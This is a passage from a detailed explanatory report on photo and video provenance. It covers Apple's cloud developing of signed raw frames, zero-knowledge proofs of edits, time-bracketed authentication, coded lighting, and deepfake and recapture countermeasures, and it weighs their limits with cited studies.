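This creates two problems for checking the finished picture *J* against the signed raw data *R*. Many different raw frames lead to the same JPEG, so nobody can recover *R* by running the process backwards. There is also no single correct *J*, because two legitimate programs will produce slightly different pictures. Someone can also mislead viewers through the settings alone, for example by darkening a picture until a person in the shadows disappears. Anyone who vouches for *J* therefore has to vouch for the program and its settings too.

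### Apple's developing service

Apple gives this job to Private Cloud Compute, a data-centre system that it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too large for a phone. Apple says the system lets nobody, including Apple, see the data it processes. When a photographer chooses to develop a negative, the phone encrypts and uploads all of it: the raw frame, the signatures of the sensor and the Secure Enclave, the device manifest, the time evidence and the camera settings. The service then works through the following steps, according to Husain and Nguyen and TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026):

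1. It decrypts the negative and checks both signatures and the time evidence.
2. It confirms that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone, and that the software that handled the image was approved.
3. It gives the image a confidence score, based on whether it has the characteristics expected of Apple's camera hardware.
4. It develops the raw frame into a JPEG.
5. It hashes the JPEG, checks for revocations and obtains a signature from Apple's signing service.

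The confidence score is the only step that relies on judging the image itself. It could presumably catch a validly signed frame that doesn't look like iPhone sensor output.

The final signature combines RSA-3072 with the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA-87 so that people can still verify the picture many years from now. This protects the JPEG only from the moment of signing. The service decides whether to accept a negative partly by checking the sensor's P-256 signature, so if P-256 turns out to be weak, the service could accept a forged negative and put a strong signature on a false picture.

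Husain and Nguyen point out that developing the photograph on the phone would keep the raw pixels there, but the developing program would have to stay trustworthy even after an intruder had taken over the operating system. Jang's design tries to achieve this with a trusted execution environment. Apple develops the photograph in its data centres instead, so a viewer has to trust the software there rather than the phone's software.

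Apple offers some evidence about that software. Before a phone sends a server the key to a request, it checks an attestation from the server and confirms that the server's software appears in a public log that Apple can add to but not rewrite. Tsai quotes Apple as saying that experts can examine the software and verify that it doesn't alter a negative during development. This is an advantage over an ordinary editing program, where a reader has to trust the program's own account of its edits.

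The evidence has gaps, however. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, note that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's programs from published source code to confirm that they match what Apple runs. The team also found that the service was skipping an access-token check that appears in the published code. The tokens are unrelated to photographs, but the finding is a good reason to examine the running programs as well as the source. Husain and Nguyen add that Apple may publish some programs up to 90 days late in some circumstances. An expert might therefore be unable to confirm that Apple developed a picture faithfully until months later, too late for an editor on a same-day deadline.

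### What the service could keep

Sending raw photographs to a company's servers also raises privacy concerns. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit questioned an anonymity guarantee that depends on Apple's cloud. Husain and Nguyen, of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, tested whether a photo-developing service could pass all the checks, return the right picture and still secretly keep information about it.

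The researchers built a small simulation with two servers and a client that stood in for the phone. Both servers resized and re-encoded photographs, a simplified substitute for developing raw data. The client accepted a reply only if a simulated hardware key had signed the hash of the server's program and that hash was in a public log. With both programs in the log, both servers passed every check and returned byte-identical files for all 27 public-domain photographs. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the client rejected the second server's replies, which confirmed that the checks were working.

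The second program did something extra after each reply. It shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels, fed it to a small neural network as if to train it, and saved part of the gradient, the numbers that say how training should adjust the network. For a network of this type and a single picture, the saved numbers are the picture's pixel values *x* multiplied by one further number, which the program also saved:

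$$\nabla_{W}\ell = (\nabla_{b}\ell)\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{\nabla_{W}\ell}{\nabla_{b}\ell}.$$

Here ∇_W ℓ is the gradient for the weights of one artificial neuron, and ∇_b ℓ is the gradient for its bias, a constant that the neuron adds. If three pixel values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the bias gradient is 0.3, the program saves weight gradients of 0.06, 0.15 and 0.27. Dividing these by 0.3 recovers the pixel values. The researchers rebuilt the small version of all 27 photographs this way, with errors of at most 6 parts in 100 million.

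Both programs predictably passed, because attestation identifies a program without showing how it behaves. The experiment is more useful for showing how little storage and time the extra work takes. The gradient took up about 48 kilobytes per photograph, and the second server replied at most 2.1 milliseconds later than the first. The neural network wasn't necessary, since a plain 64 by 64 thumbnail would fit in 12 kilobytes. But using one shows a problem with privacy promises, because a company could truthfully say that it keeps no photographs while keeping training data that amounts to the same thing.

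Husain and Nguyen say clearly that their work doesn't show that Apple keeps or learns from anyone's photographs. They couldn't test the real service because outsiders can't run their own programs on Apple's servers. Their simulation also leaves out some of Apple's protections. Apple requires its servers to keep nothing after a request, and an expert who examined the second program would probably notice it writing to disk. The experiment does show that the phone's automatic check can't establish privacy by itself, so privacy depends on people examining the software. Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple ban the developing program from computing gradients and similar data, block its access to storage and outside communication by default, and let independent reviewers confirm these restrictions.

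According to Apple's privacy notice, the service sends sensor identifiers and some photo metadata to Apple, and some records, such as photo IDs, may remain after a user turns the feature off. Apple promises that an outside observer can't link two pictures from the same phone, but Apple itself may know more than an outsider. This matters to a photographer who fears a government that could pressure the company.

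### Proving that only permitted edits were made

Cryptographers have been working on replacing the trusted service with zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that lets anyone check that a statement about hidden information is true without seeing the information. For a photograph, the hidden information is the original picture and its signature, and the statement is that the published picture was made from that original using only permitted edits.

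More exactly, if *I* is the original, σ its signature and *T* a permitted edit, the proof shows that somebody knows an *I* and a σ for which

$$\operatorname{Verify}_{pk}(H(I), \sigma) = \text{accept} \quad \text{and} \quad J = T(I).$$

The person who edits the picture makes the proof, and the reader doesn't need to trust that person or the editing software. The reader still has to trust the camera, because the proof is only as reliable as the signature on *I*.

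Naveh and Tromer built the first working system of this kind, *PhotoProof* (2016), at Tel Aviv University. Whoever sets up the system chooses which edits to permit, and the prototype allowed cropping, flipping, rotation, and changes of brightness and contrast. Each editor's proof also covers all the earlier proofs, so a reader only has to check the last one. The proof does not reveal the cropped-out parts of the picture or which of the permitted edits an editor made.

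To make such a proof, a program has to express the edit as a long list of simple arithmetic conditions. Ordinary image code translates badly into this form, and much of the work went into finding shortcuts. Rotating a picture by an angle α, for example, requires *a* = tan(α/2) and *b* = sin α, which are awkward to compute with these conditions. Naveh and Tromer let the editor's program supply the values, along with *c* = sin(α/2) and *d* = cos(α/2), and the proof only has to confirm that they fit together:

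$$c^2 + d^2 = 1, \qquad da = c, \qquad 2cd = b.$$

Even so, a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, about the size of an icon, needed 12.5 million conditions. Proving each edit took 306 seconds on a desktop computer. The proof was under 3 kilobytes and took half a second to check, but the editor needed a 2.6-gigabyte key file. Naveh and Tromer estimated that a 1024 by 1024 picture would take up to 100 times as long, or about 8.5 hours.

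Six years later, *ZK-IMG* (2022) could prove edits to high-definition pictures on ordinary hardware, for as little as $0.48 each. More recent systems can handle the 30 or so megapixels of a good camera. *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) compared its own system with *VIMz* and with the system in *Trust Nobody* (Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues), which was designed for laptops. Each system had to prove, on a laptop with 36 gigabytes of memory, that someone had cropped away half of a 33-megapixel picture.

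| | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 403 seconds | 63 seconds | 363 MB | 27 GB |
| Trust Nobody | 1,830 seconds | 297 seconds | 129 KB | 3 GB |
| VIMz | 6,730 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB | 9 GB |

PhotoProof proved about 54 pixels per second and HyperVerITAS about 83,000, so proving has become roughly 1,500 times faster in ten years. The comparison is loose because the computers differ and PhotoProof's proofs covered any of its edits, while the HyperVerITAS proof covers only a crop.

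Each system in the table is slow or bulky at a different stage. With VIMz, a picture desk would wait almost two hours for the proof, but readers could check it in half a second. HyperVerITAS takes less than seven minutes, but its 363 MB proof is more than three times the size of the uncompressed picture (about 100 MB). Naveh and Tromer pointed out that if a proof doesn't have to be short, an editor could simply attach the signed original, so the only advantage of such a large proof is that it keeps the original secret. Greiner and colleagues think they can reduce the size. Another version of their system produces proofs of about 50 kilobytes, but on the laptop it ran out of memory for pictures above 8 megapixels.

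Another obstacle, besides speed, is that HyperVerITAS so far supports only cropping and conversion to greyscale. It also requires the camera to sign a special hash, because proving anything about a hidden 90 MB file under SHA-256 takes far too much computation. Most cameras sign SHA-256 hashes, so they would have to change. Splitting the picture into tiles and proving each one separately makes SHA-256 manageable, though the proofs take somewhat longer and are somewhat larger.

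JPEG compression is a further problem, since almost every published photograph goes through it. According to *ZK-JPEG* (Dittmer, Near and colleagues, 2026), earlier proofs stop working once a photograph is compressed. The paper's tool proves that a program compressed a hidden original correctly, and it can include other edits in the same proof with little overhead. Proofs for edited video already existed, and *zk-Cinema* (Frolov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces new techniques for producing them efficiently.

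A more basic problem for signing sensors is that PhotoProof and HyperVerITAS both start from a finished colour picture, with red, green and blue values for every pixel, so neither proves that raw data was developed properly. Simple demosaicing is mostly averaging and might fit the existing methods, but Husain and Nguyen warn that efficient proofs for modern processing, which may include neural networks, still take substantial resources to build. Apple could not replace its developing service with any of these systems today.

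Some methods take less computation but do less. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes a signature that stays valid after cropping but not after scaling or blurring, and reports that it is smaller and faster than general proofs. Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, leave the pixels alone and prove facts about the signed record. A photographer could prove that a picture of a collapsed bridge was taken near the bridge without revealing exactly where they stood. Such a proof takes seconds to make and milliseconds to check, mainly because a location contains much less data than a picture.

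No proof can establish which edits should be permitted. Nearly every list of permitted edits includes cropping, and newspapers allow it, but a crop can remove the police line in front of a crowd or the second person in a fight. The proof would still be valid, and because it hides the original, the reader couldn't find out what was missing.

### Keeping the signed original

The simplest approach is to keep the signed original so that people can compare it with the edited photograph. *ZK-IMG* notes that if the original can be released, a reader can repeat the edits and check whether they produce the same picture. This requires no cryptography beyond the signature, and the reader can also see what a crop removed.

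Forensic photographers have long kept an archive image, an exact copy of what the camera first recorded, and worked only on copies of it, as guidelines quoted in an old Adobe guide recommend. Apple's reference image applies the same practice to phone photos. *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (iClarified, 2026) describes the feature as a way to verify what the camera captured before anyone edited the photo, and *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (Pogorelec, 2026) also emphasises the unalterable original. A newspaper could brighten and crop the ordinary photo and publish the developed reference image beside it, so that readers who doubt the edited version can compare the two.

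Comparing a picture with raw data is harder than comparing two pictures because the reader has to develop *R* first. Unless they use the same program and settings as the publisher, the pixels won't match exactly. Husain and Nguyen suggest an open developing program that always gives the same output for the same input, so that anyone could repeat the development. They expect it would be difficult to standardise the corrections that each maker's hardware needs. For many purposes, such as checking whether someone added a tank to a street, a rough development of the signed frame is enough.

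The main drawback of sharing the original is privacy. The original shows the bystander whose face the editor blurred and the house number that the crop removed, and an undeveloped Apple negative also carries details that identify the phone. A news agency can keep the original in its archive and show it to a court or a fact-checker under agreed conditions, which makes this the best choice for organisations that people can call and question. An anonymous witness who can't release the original safely instead needs either a proof, which is still slow, or a service they trust with the picture.

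### Cameras that invent detail

The development described so far stays close to what the sensor measured. Phone cameras increasingly also use generative AI, particularly for digital zoom and for photographs in the dark, where the sensor records too little detail. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong. Most of the team works at Samsung's AI centre in Toronto or did during the research, so they have some knowledge of how phone cameras work.

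In one example, AI zoom turned the letters R and M on a licence plate into A and N, and made an 8 look like a B. In others, it changed a brown eye to green and the word "mail" to "mall". An AI tool for dark scenes made a photograph more attractive but made a QR code in it unreadable. The team picked some of its text examples by hand, and it says that most invented detail, such as sharper edges or texture, is harmless. But it warns that a zoomed photograph could become evidence against the owner of the wrong car.

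If a camera's AI processing puts the wrong letters on a licence plate and the camera signs the finished picture, the signature will be valid even though the letters are false. This can happen with real light coming through the lens and without anyone tampering with the sensor, the key or the firmware. Signing the raw frame avoids this because the AI hasn't altered it yet, but the problem can return when someone develops the frame. A service that develops it with generative AI could put the same false letters into a properly signed JPEG.

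It is hard to say where recording ends and inventing begins, because two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are already estimates. Demosaicing bases its estimates mainly on neighbouring pixels in the same picture, while a generative model also draws on what other pictures looked like. Masud and colleagues trace the difference to training. A model trained only to match the true image tends to produce a blur where the detail is uncertain, while one rewarded for realistic output produces sharp letters that may be the wrong ones.

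An earlier Samsung method stored a map of the pixels that AI might have invented. Masud and colleagues go further and let the user recover the picture as it was before the AI step. At the moment of capture, the camera still has both versions. It trains a very small neural network to predict the difference between them, and stores the network in the photo's metadata. To undo the AI step, a program runs the network on the finished picture and subtracts the result:

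$$\hat{x} = y - \Theta\big(p, \Phi(y)\big).$$

Here *y* is the finished picture, *x̂* is the recovered one and *p* is the position of each pixel. Φ is a part of the network that engineers train in advance for each type of processing, and Θ is a part that the camera adjusts for each photograph. Together they take up 180 KB, less than most photographs. When the team instead stored the difference as a compressed image of the same file size, recovery was much less accurate.

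On three sets of test pictures, the method came closer to the earlier image than any other method given the same few seconds to adjust. Its typical error on ordinary photographs was about 2% of the brightness range. A large network used to undo the AI step without any stored data did nearly as well on ordinary photographs, but failed on dark scenes because it had no way to determine how dark the original had been.

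The method isn't ready for phones. Adjusting the network took about 3 seconds per photograph on a powerful graphics processor, and the team hasn't tried it on a phone. Makers rarely publish the intermediate images their cameras produce, so the tests used public picture collections and publicly available AI models instead. The recovered image is also a neural network's estimate, although the network was trained only to match the earlier image. In a dispute over one letter on a licence plate, a signed copy of the earlier image would be better evidence.

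The team leaves protecting the stored network to others. A camera could sign the network and the picture together, so that nobody could replace the network with one that "recovers" something else. Camera makers would first have to agree to tell users that the picture may differ from the recorded scene.

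## Tying a recording to its time and to the event recorded

An accurately processed photograph from a signing sensor can still mislead people if someone posts it as current news three years later. To detect this, a viewer needs evidence of when the sensor recorded the scene.

Most cameras take the time from a clock that the owner can set. A phone usually gets the time from its network, but someone who controls the operating system can change it. The Pixel 10's separate clock is better because its owner can't set it, though a viewer still has to trust the phone. Apple argues that a time-stamp from the general operating system isn't good enough for a photograph used as proof.

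C2PA uses outside time-stamping authorities to show that a file existed by a certain time, but the file could be much older. In their IBM patent *Digital recording system with time-bracketed authentication by on-line challenges* (1998), Bennett, DiVincenzo and Linsker point out that someone could stage and film a scene, get a genuine time-stamp later, and claim that the film showed events from any earlier date.

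### How a time bracket works

Bennett (2003), in *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication*, traces the time bracket to two old methods, which it combines. A kidnapper photographs a hostage with that day's newspaper to show that the hostage was alive when the paper came out. An inventor mails a sealed description of an invention to their own address so that the postmark shows it existed by that day.

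A public source, which Bennett calls a beacon, publishes an unpredictable value *r* at a known time *t*₀. The recorder makes *r* part of the recording *m*, then sends the hash H(*m*) to a trusted repository, which stores it with its time of arrival, *t*₁. Nobody could have put *r* into a recording before *t*₀, and nobody could have hashed the recording before it existed, so

$$t_0 < t_{\text{capture}} < t_1.$$

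Suppose two phones photograph the same cracked bridge, one with a network connection and the other in a valley without one.

| | Connected phone | Offline phone |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon publishes the last value the phone receives | 11:15:00 | 09:45:00 |
| Photographer takes the picture | 11:20:00 | 11:20:00 |
| Repository receives the hash | 11:20:02 | 16:30:00 |
| Length of the bracket | 5 minutes 2 seconds | 6 hours 45 minutes |

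Suppose an engineer inspected the bridge at 13:00 and reported no crack. The connected phone's picture shows that the crack was there more than an hour and a half earlier. The offline phone's picture can't show whether the crack was there at 13:00, because its bracket runs from before the inspection to well after it. A phone's owner can widen the bracket on purpose by staying offline, but can't make it exclude the true time. Doing so would require either using a beacon value before it was published or timestamping the picture's hash before the picture existed.

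A time bracket dates the recording but not the things in it. To show why an earliest time matters, the patent gives the example of a motorist who photographs a damaged car after an accident and hides that most of the damage came from an earlier one. A correct time bracket on that photograph wouldn't expose the fraud unless the insurer also had a dated picture from before the later accident.

Bennett also wanted witnesses without special equipment to be able to show when a recording was made. A large event such as an earthquake sets the earliest time a recording of it could have been made, because nobody knew beforehand which buildings would fall. To show how a witness could establish the latest time, Bennett imagines someone who has filmed a war crime and has no post, telephone or internet. They could bury the tape and scatter a thousand slips of paper printed with a 64-bit hash of the video,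 so that people who found the slips could later testify to the date. A 64-bit hash is too short today, since a dishonest witness could find two files with the same hash after about 2³², or four billion, tries. A full SHA-256 hash is long enough and still fits on a slip of paper.

### Who supplies the random value

Anyone who knows a beacon's values in advance can put one in a recording before it is published, so the value no longer proves the earliest time the recording could have been made. Outsiders can't confirm that a beacon's operator doesn't know the values in advance. Bennett proposes combining several independent beacons bit by bit with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 combine to give 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one operator is honest and no operator can see the others' values before choosing their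 own.

To stop a dishonest operator from waiting to see the other values, each beacon commits to its value before revealing it. At time *t* it publishes

$$\big(t,\; H(r_t),\; r_{t-\delta}\big),$$

which is the hash of its newest value together with the value it committed to δ seconds earlier. A user checks each revealed value against the earlier hash and leaves out any beacon that fails.

The repository can also consist of several independent services. The user sends them only a hash of the recording, which keeps the recording private. The services hash that again and publish the result, because otherwise they might have to publish offensive material that somebody submitted in place of a hash.

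### Apple's two time-stamps

A beacon's value proves little about when a picture was taken if it is only stored beside the picture in a file, because anyone could put today's value next to an old photograph and hash the two together. Something has to show that the value was there at the moment of capture.

In Apple's system, the sensor's signature shows that a frame was recorded after a certain time. An iPhone regularly asks Apple's time-stamping service for a signed token and keeps only the latest one. According to Apple, this happens every 15 minutes on average worldwide, depending on the local network. Only Apple can make its signature, so nobody else can predict a future token. Husain and Nguyen write that the sensor signs the raw frame together with a hash that covers the timestamp material. A frame signed with the 11:15 token therefore comes from after 11:15.

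After capture, the phone requests another token to set the latest possible capture time. The sensor can't have signed that token at capture, so the token presumably covers a hash of the signed frame. TechSpot reports that an offline phone can add the token later, which produces the wide bracket in the right-hand column of the table. With a good connection, the token the phone holds at capture will be about seven and a half minutes old on average, if tokens arrive at even intervals, and the bracket will usually be less than 15 minutes long. That is precise enough to expose a three-year-old negative presented as new, but not nearly enough to show which of two cars entered a junction first.

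Apple's bracket relies on the trusted-sensor assumption both for the sensor signing real light and for it signing that light together with the current token. Someone who extracted a sensor's key could sign an invented frame with a fresh token, and the bracket would be correct even though the frame recorded no real scene.

### Lighting the scene with the public value

Bennett, DiVincenzo and Linsker wanted recordings that people could trust even if they distrusted the camera's maker and operator. Their solution was to let the public value change the scene, so that the value's effects appear in the recording.

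In the patent's main design, a camera receives a new 64-bit value, called a challenge, every second. Half of the bits choose one of 2³² scan patterns for an infrared laser, which sweeps across most of the scene several times before the next challenge arrives. The other half set the aim and zoom of an additional camera. At the end of each second, the device sends the repository a hash of that second's video, including the effects of the challenge. Each second of video therefore has its own earliest and latest possible time of creation.

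If a forger edits the video after its hash has reached the repository, the video will no longer match the hash. A forger who prepares a fake beforehand doesn't know where the laser will fall. The forger therefore has only the interval between the challenge and the hash to work out how the light would have moved over every surface in the fake scene and what the additional camera would have seen close up.

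Bennett and colleagues thought this would be hard to fake because simulating the laser on prerecorded footage would take a lot of computing power, and the unpredictable zoom would require a large store of realistic detail about every part of the scene. For a person in a studio, they added random instructions, such as raising a hand, and loud bursts of sound that would make the person flinch. Bennett later suggested actions that are easy to do but hard to draw, such as blowing soap bubbles. He expected professional equipment to achieve brackets of a few seconds.

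The latest time in such a bracket depends on the hash function, and the earliest depends on how fast a computer can produce a convincing scene, as Bennett acknowledged. If someone could simulate the lighting in real time, a complete fake would match every hash in the repository.

### Generators that keep up with the clock

That premise has become much weaker. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that generates 720p video at 24 frames per second while a user moves through the scene. A month earlier the company Decart presented MirageLSD, which transforms live video with a delay of less than 40 milliseconds per frame. Both systems are more than a year old, and their processing time would easily fit inside a bracket of a few seconds.

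*Personalized Video Relighting With an At-Home Light Stage* (2023) trains a model to redraw a person's face under different light in real time, using recordings of that person in front of a monitor. A forger would therefore probably find it easiest to fake a single face lit by a soft, slowly changing lamp.

Light that looks plausible can still be physically wrong. The forger has only seconds to generate it, while an analyst with the record of challenges can later spend weeks checking whether each shadow fits the shape of the room. A fast laser pattern crossing a cluttered scene gives the analyst much more to check than a lamp does. It is still unknown how well current generators would do against the patent's full design. Until someone tests this directly, it would be unwise to treat a short bracket as proof that no computer could have made the video.

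Longer brackets have lost more of their value. Bennett thought that even a one-day bracket would considerably reduce the scope for falsification, which made sense when a good fake took weeks of skilled work. With a generator that runs in real time, a forger can make 1,440 versions of a one-minute clip in a day and choose the best. A one-day bracket still shows that footage containing the challenge wasn't recorded a year earlier, unless the forger added the challenge's effects to old footage.

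Video calls use the same idea with an immediate check. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) describes showing a pattern on a participant's screen and looking for its reflection in their eyes. The method was tested on Zoom against two face-swapping programs. The pattern needed very high contrast, probably because the call's compression removes fine detail, but this also meant that indoor lighting had little effect. The relighting model, though useful to forgers, can also help detect fakes by estimating from a face what its monitor was displaying. If the estimate doesn't match what the caller shared, the face may be fake.

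### A secret code in the lamps

*Noise-Coded Illumination*, by Michael, Hao and colleagues at Cornell (2025), describes a method that doesn't depend on limiting a forger's time. Lamps flicker faintly according to a secret code, so even a forger with months to work doesn't know what to imitate. Nobody has to control the cameras, so the method suits speeches and interviews that strangers film.

For one point in the scene, let *l* be the strength of the lamp, *r* the fraction of its light that reaches the camera from that point, *c*(*t*) the code and *n*(*t*) the ordinary noise. The camera records

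$$y(t) = \big(l + c(t)\big)\,r + n(t), \qquad \hat r = \frac{\sum_t c(t)\,y(t)}{\sum_t c(t)^2}.$$

Multiplying each frame by the code and adding the results cancels the steady light and most of the noise, because the code averages zero and has no relation to the noise. Suppose a lamp has a steady strength of 100, the code adds +1, −1, −1 and +1 to it over four frames, and a wall returns half the light. Ignoring noise, the camera records 50.5, 49.5, 49.5 and 50.5. Multiplying by the code and adding gives 2, and dividing by 4 gives 0.5, the fraction of light the wall returns. If someone pastes in an object with a constant brightness of 50, the sum is zero.

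Doing this for every pixel produces what the team calls a code image, which shows the scene as if only the coded lamp were on. The team used a generative model to add a surveillance camera to the back wall in a lecture video, and the added camera reflected no coded light. Matching the code against the video also shows when each moment took place. In a staged television interview, the team replaced the guest's answers with remarks from an earlier sound check, and the code showed that those remarks came before the questions.

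The code uses frequencies between 2 and 9 hertz, slow enough for ordinary video to record and for the signal to survive compression, and varies least at the frequencies where people notice flicker most. The team used computer and television screens, and a commercial LED lamp costing under $50 that needed some changes to its electronics. The tests covered nine real scenes, including a public event where more than 100 attendees didn't notice the code. The method also worked on video from popular hosting sites. The paper mostly presents recovered images and measurements of signal strength, and gives no overall detection rate.

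Michael and colleagues describe several conditions in which the method gives weak results or none:

- Sunlight can drown the code. In the outdoor test, matching the whole picture to the code failed, and the team had to use the parts in shade.
- Black objects, deep shadows and overexposed areas carry little or no code.
- Constant movement blurs the code images, and extreme compression destroys them before it destroys the timing evidence.
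- An edit that changes only how much light a surface reflects, such as the colour of a jacket, is especially hard to detect.

Whoever holds the code could also use it to make a convincing fake, so an organiser who wants the public's trust may need somebody else to keep it.

A rival team at Columbia University and MIT objects that the flicker doesn't depend on what happens in the scene, so a forger could copy it from a real video onto a fake. Michael and colleagues at Cornell had considered forgers who know about the code, and found that the resulting fakes tended to contain traces of the original scene, because the copied signal includes a picture of it. This partly answers the objection, but it relies on an analyst examining the code images carefully, and the Cornell team agrees that its method should be part of a wider investigation.

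Light can also carry a code in its colour. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) switches LEDs between two mixtures of wavelengths that both look like ordinary white light to people but look different to a camera sensor. The paper proposes cameras that detect the code and refuse to record in restricted areas. The code could also reveal that someone filmed a video somewhere other than the claimed place.

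### Projecting a summary of the speech

*Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (Schwartz, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the rival team's own system, VeriLight, which is designed to protect videos of public speeches. It projects a coded description of the speaker's face and lips. Bennett had earlier experimented with a lamp whose brightness followed a speaker's voice, so that the video would contain visible evidence of the sound.

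A small unit near the speaker contains a camera and a projector that costs $299. Every 4.5 seconds it takes these steps:

1. It measures the speaker's identity and the movements of the face and lips.
2. It reduces each set of measurements to a 150-bit hash and adds a window number, a date and the unit's own number.
3. It computes an authentication tag with a secret key, as Canon's old system did.
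4. It projects the result as faint flickering squares on a wall, curtain or podium during the next 4.5 seconds, so that every camera that has the surface in view records it.

SHA-256 wouldn't work for the measurements, because a camera at the side of the room gets slightly different numbers and would produce an unrelated hash. VeriLight uses a type of hash that gives similar results for similar inputs. Each bit differs with a probability proportional to the angle θ between the two lists of measurements, so on average

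$$\text{differing bits} = 150 \times \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}.$$

Two lip-movement signals with a correlation of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, and their hashes differ in about 15 bits. Two unrelated signals are 90 degrees apart, and their hashes differ in about 75 bits. The checking software recovers the projected hash from a published video, computes another from the face in the video, and reports a fake if the two hashes differ in too many bits.

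The projector can send only 1,044 bits in each window, including error-correction bits. A P-256 signature takes up 512 bits, so the team uses a shorter tag. As with Canon's system, checking the tag requires the secret key, so the check has to run on a service that the public trusts to guard that key.

In the main test, 20 people read speeches in front of four cameras, and the team made more than 2,000 deepfakes from the recordings. VeriLight caught all of them, while ten conventional deepfake detectors did much worse on the same videos. Most of VeriLight's mistakes were genuine videos that it labelled fake. In a separate study, participants were usually no better than chance at noticing the projection. The team also trained deepfake programs to pass the check, and one learned to do so by leaving the speaker's real lip movements almost unchanged, which defeats the purpose of a fake.

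Short edits are harder to detect. When a fake replaced at least 1.35 seconds of a 4.5-second window, VeriLight scored 0.90 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of real from fake and 0.5 is guessing. For edits of about half a second, which may be long enough to turn "do" into "do not", the score fell to 0.72.

The tested range is also short. Schwartz and colleagues' system supports recordings from up to 3 metres away and 60 degrees to the side, with a still camera. Optical zoom extends the distance, but most of the audience at a rally would be out of range. The projection fails when the surrounding light is about 20 times brighter than in a typical room, or when someone crops the projected area out of the video. The system checks only the face and lips, so it doesn't protect the background or the speaker's clothes. If someone replaces only the sound, viewers have to notice for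 themselves that the words don't match the lips.

An earlier system, TalkLock, did deal with sound. Shahid and Roy (2023), of the University of Maryland, designed it to let speakers protect their words even when strangers record them. A changing QR code beside the speaker carries features of the audio. According to Schwartz and colleagues, who were presenting a competing system, TalkLock's accuracy was below 90% at distances of more than two feet (60 centimetres) or with background noise. A large flickering QR code on a podium is also harder to accept than an invisible projection.

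### OriginStory and the speaker's body

Speech produces physical signals that a microphone alone doesn't measure. OriginStory, a project by Visar Berisha, Daniel Bliss and Julie Liss at Arizona State University, pairs a microphone with sensors that pick up these signals from the speaker's throat and mouth. The signals rise, fall and stop with the sound. The device compares the two, and if they match, it marks the audio as human speech at the moment of recording. A cloned voice that a program inserts into the audio has no matching signals from a body.

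In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission named OriginStory one of the winners of its Voice Cloning Challenge, a contest for ideas to protect people from cloned voices. The prize was for a promising proposal and does not establish its error rates. A court or a bank would most need to know how often the microphone accepts sound that no person in front of it produced, and how often it rejects a real speaker who whispers, has a hoarse voice or has had throat surgery.

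The approach also needs new hardware close enough to the speaker's body to take the measurements. It could suit a call centre, a broadcaster's studio or a phone held to the face, but it can't help with a speech that someone in the audience records on an ordinary phone. The trusted-sensor assumption now covers the body sensors and the program that compares the signals, as well as the microphone. The mark shows that a living person spoke but not who it was, so an impressionist reading out a forged confession would pass.

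## When a real sensor records a fake scene

An impressionist can get past OriginStory because its sensors record a living person speaking. Similarly, if someone photographs a fake picture on a television screen, a signing camera signs the result like any other photograph. Recording existing or synthetic media from a screen, print or loudspeaker is called recapture.

When someone photographs a fake image on a television, the camera works as designed. Its sensor records real light, its key stays secret, and a time bracket correctly dates the photograph. Nikon's Z6 III signed a fake because its firmware accepted data from a memory card, and a maker can fix firmware. That kind of fix wouldn't stop a recaptured picture, which comes in through the lens.

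In one example from *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025), the team started with a photograph of a real scene that included a wallet. They removed the wallet digitally, displayed the edited picture on a television and photographed the screen with a phone. The resulting photograph looks like an ordinary picture of a place where there was never a wallet.

The team also tested whether people can spot recaptured photographs. At the University of California, Irvine, 43 adults each sorted 16 photographs, eight originals and eight recaptured from large, high-quality televisions. They knew that some were recaptures but got only 50.15% right, when guessing would give 50%. They identified 44.19% of the recaptures and seem to have recognised 56.1% of the originals. (The paper reports the second figure as a false-alarm rate, but that would make the overall score 44%.) The group was small, young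 and from one university, so the exact score may not hold for everyone. But people reading the news aren't looking for recaptures, so they would probably do no better.

### Why moving the signature doesn't help

Designers have gradually moved the signing step closer to the lens, and each move shuts out fakes that could be inserted after the new signing point. A signing sensor signs the raw frame as soon as its pixels have measured the light. But if the light from a screen differs from the light of a real scene by less than the sensor can measure, both produce the same frame apart from random noise, and both get a valid signature. Signing can't happen any earlier because there is no data to sign until the pixels measure the light.

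A trusted sensor can still record a fake scene playing on a television, because the television is part of the physical world. The signed recording accurately preserves what the sensor captured. Viewers go wrong when they infer from "a sensor recorded this" that "this happened".

To pass as a real scene, a screen only has to imitate what the camera's sensor measures. For an ordinary photograph, that is the amount of red, green and blue light arriving from each direction. The screen doesn't have to reproduce how far away each object would be. Countermeasures therefore either look for small errors in the imitation or have the camera measure something else as well, such as distance.

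### Staged scenes and the "analog hole"

In *The trustworthy digital camera*, Friedman (1993), working at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed a signing camera to stop personal computers from making doctored photographs more common. Friedman acknowledged in the abstract that it would always be possible to lie with a photograph, for example by using false perspective or a misleading caption.

*How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (Boneh, Grotto and colleagues, 2019) describes how someone could play an unsigned deepfake on a screen and film it with an approved signing camera. The paper calls this the "analog hole", a term already used in copy protection, where people could always record a protected film or song while it played. Boneh and colleagues thought it would be hard to find traces of the screen in the recording, though other evidence, such as a signed location,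 might expose the fake.

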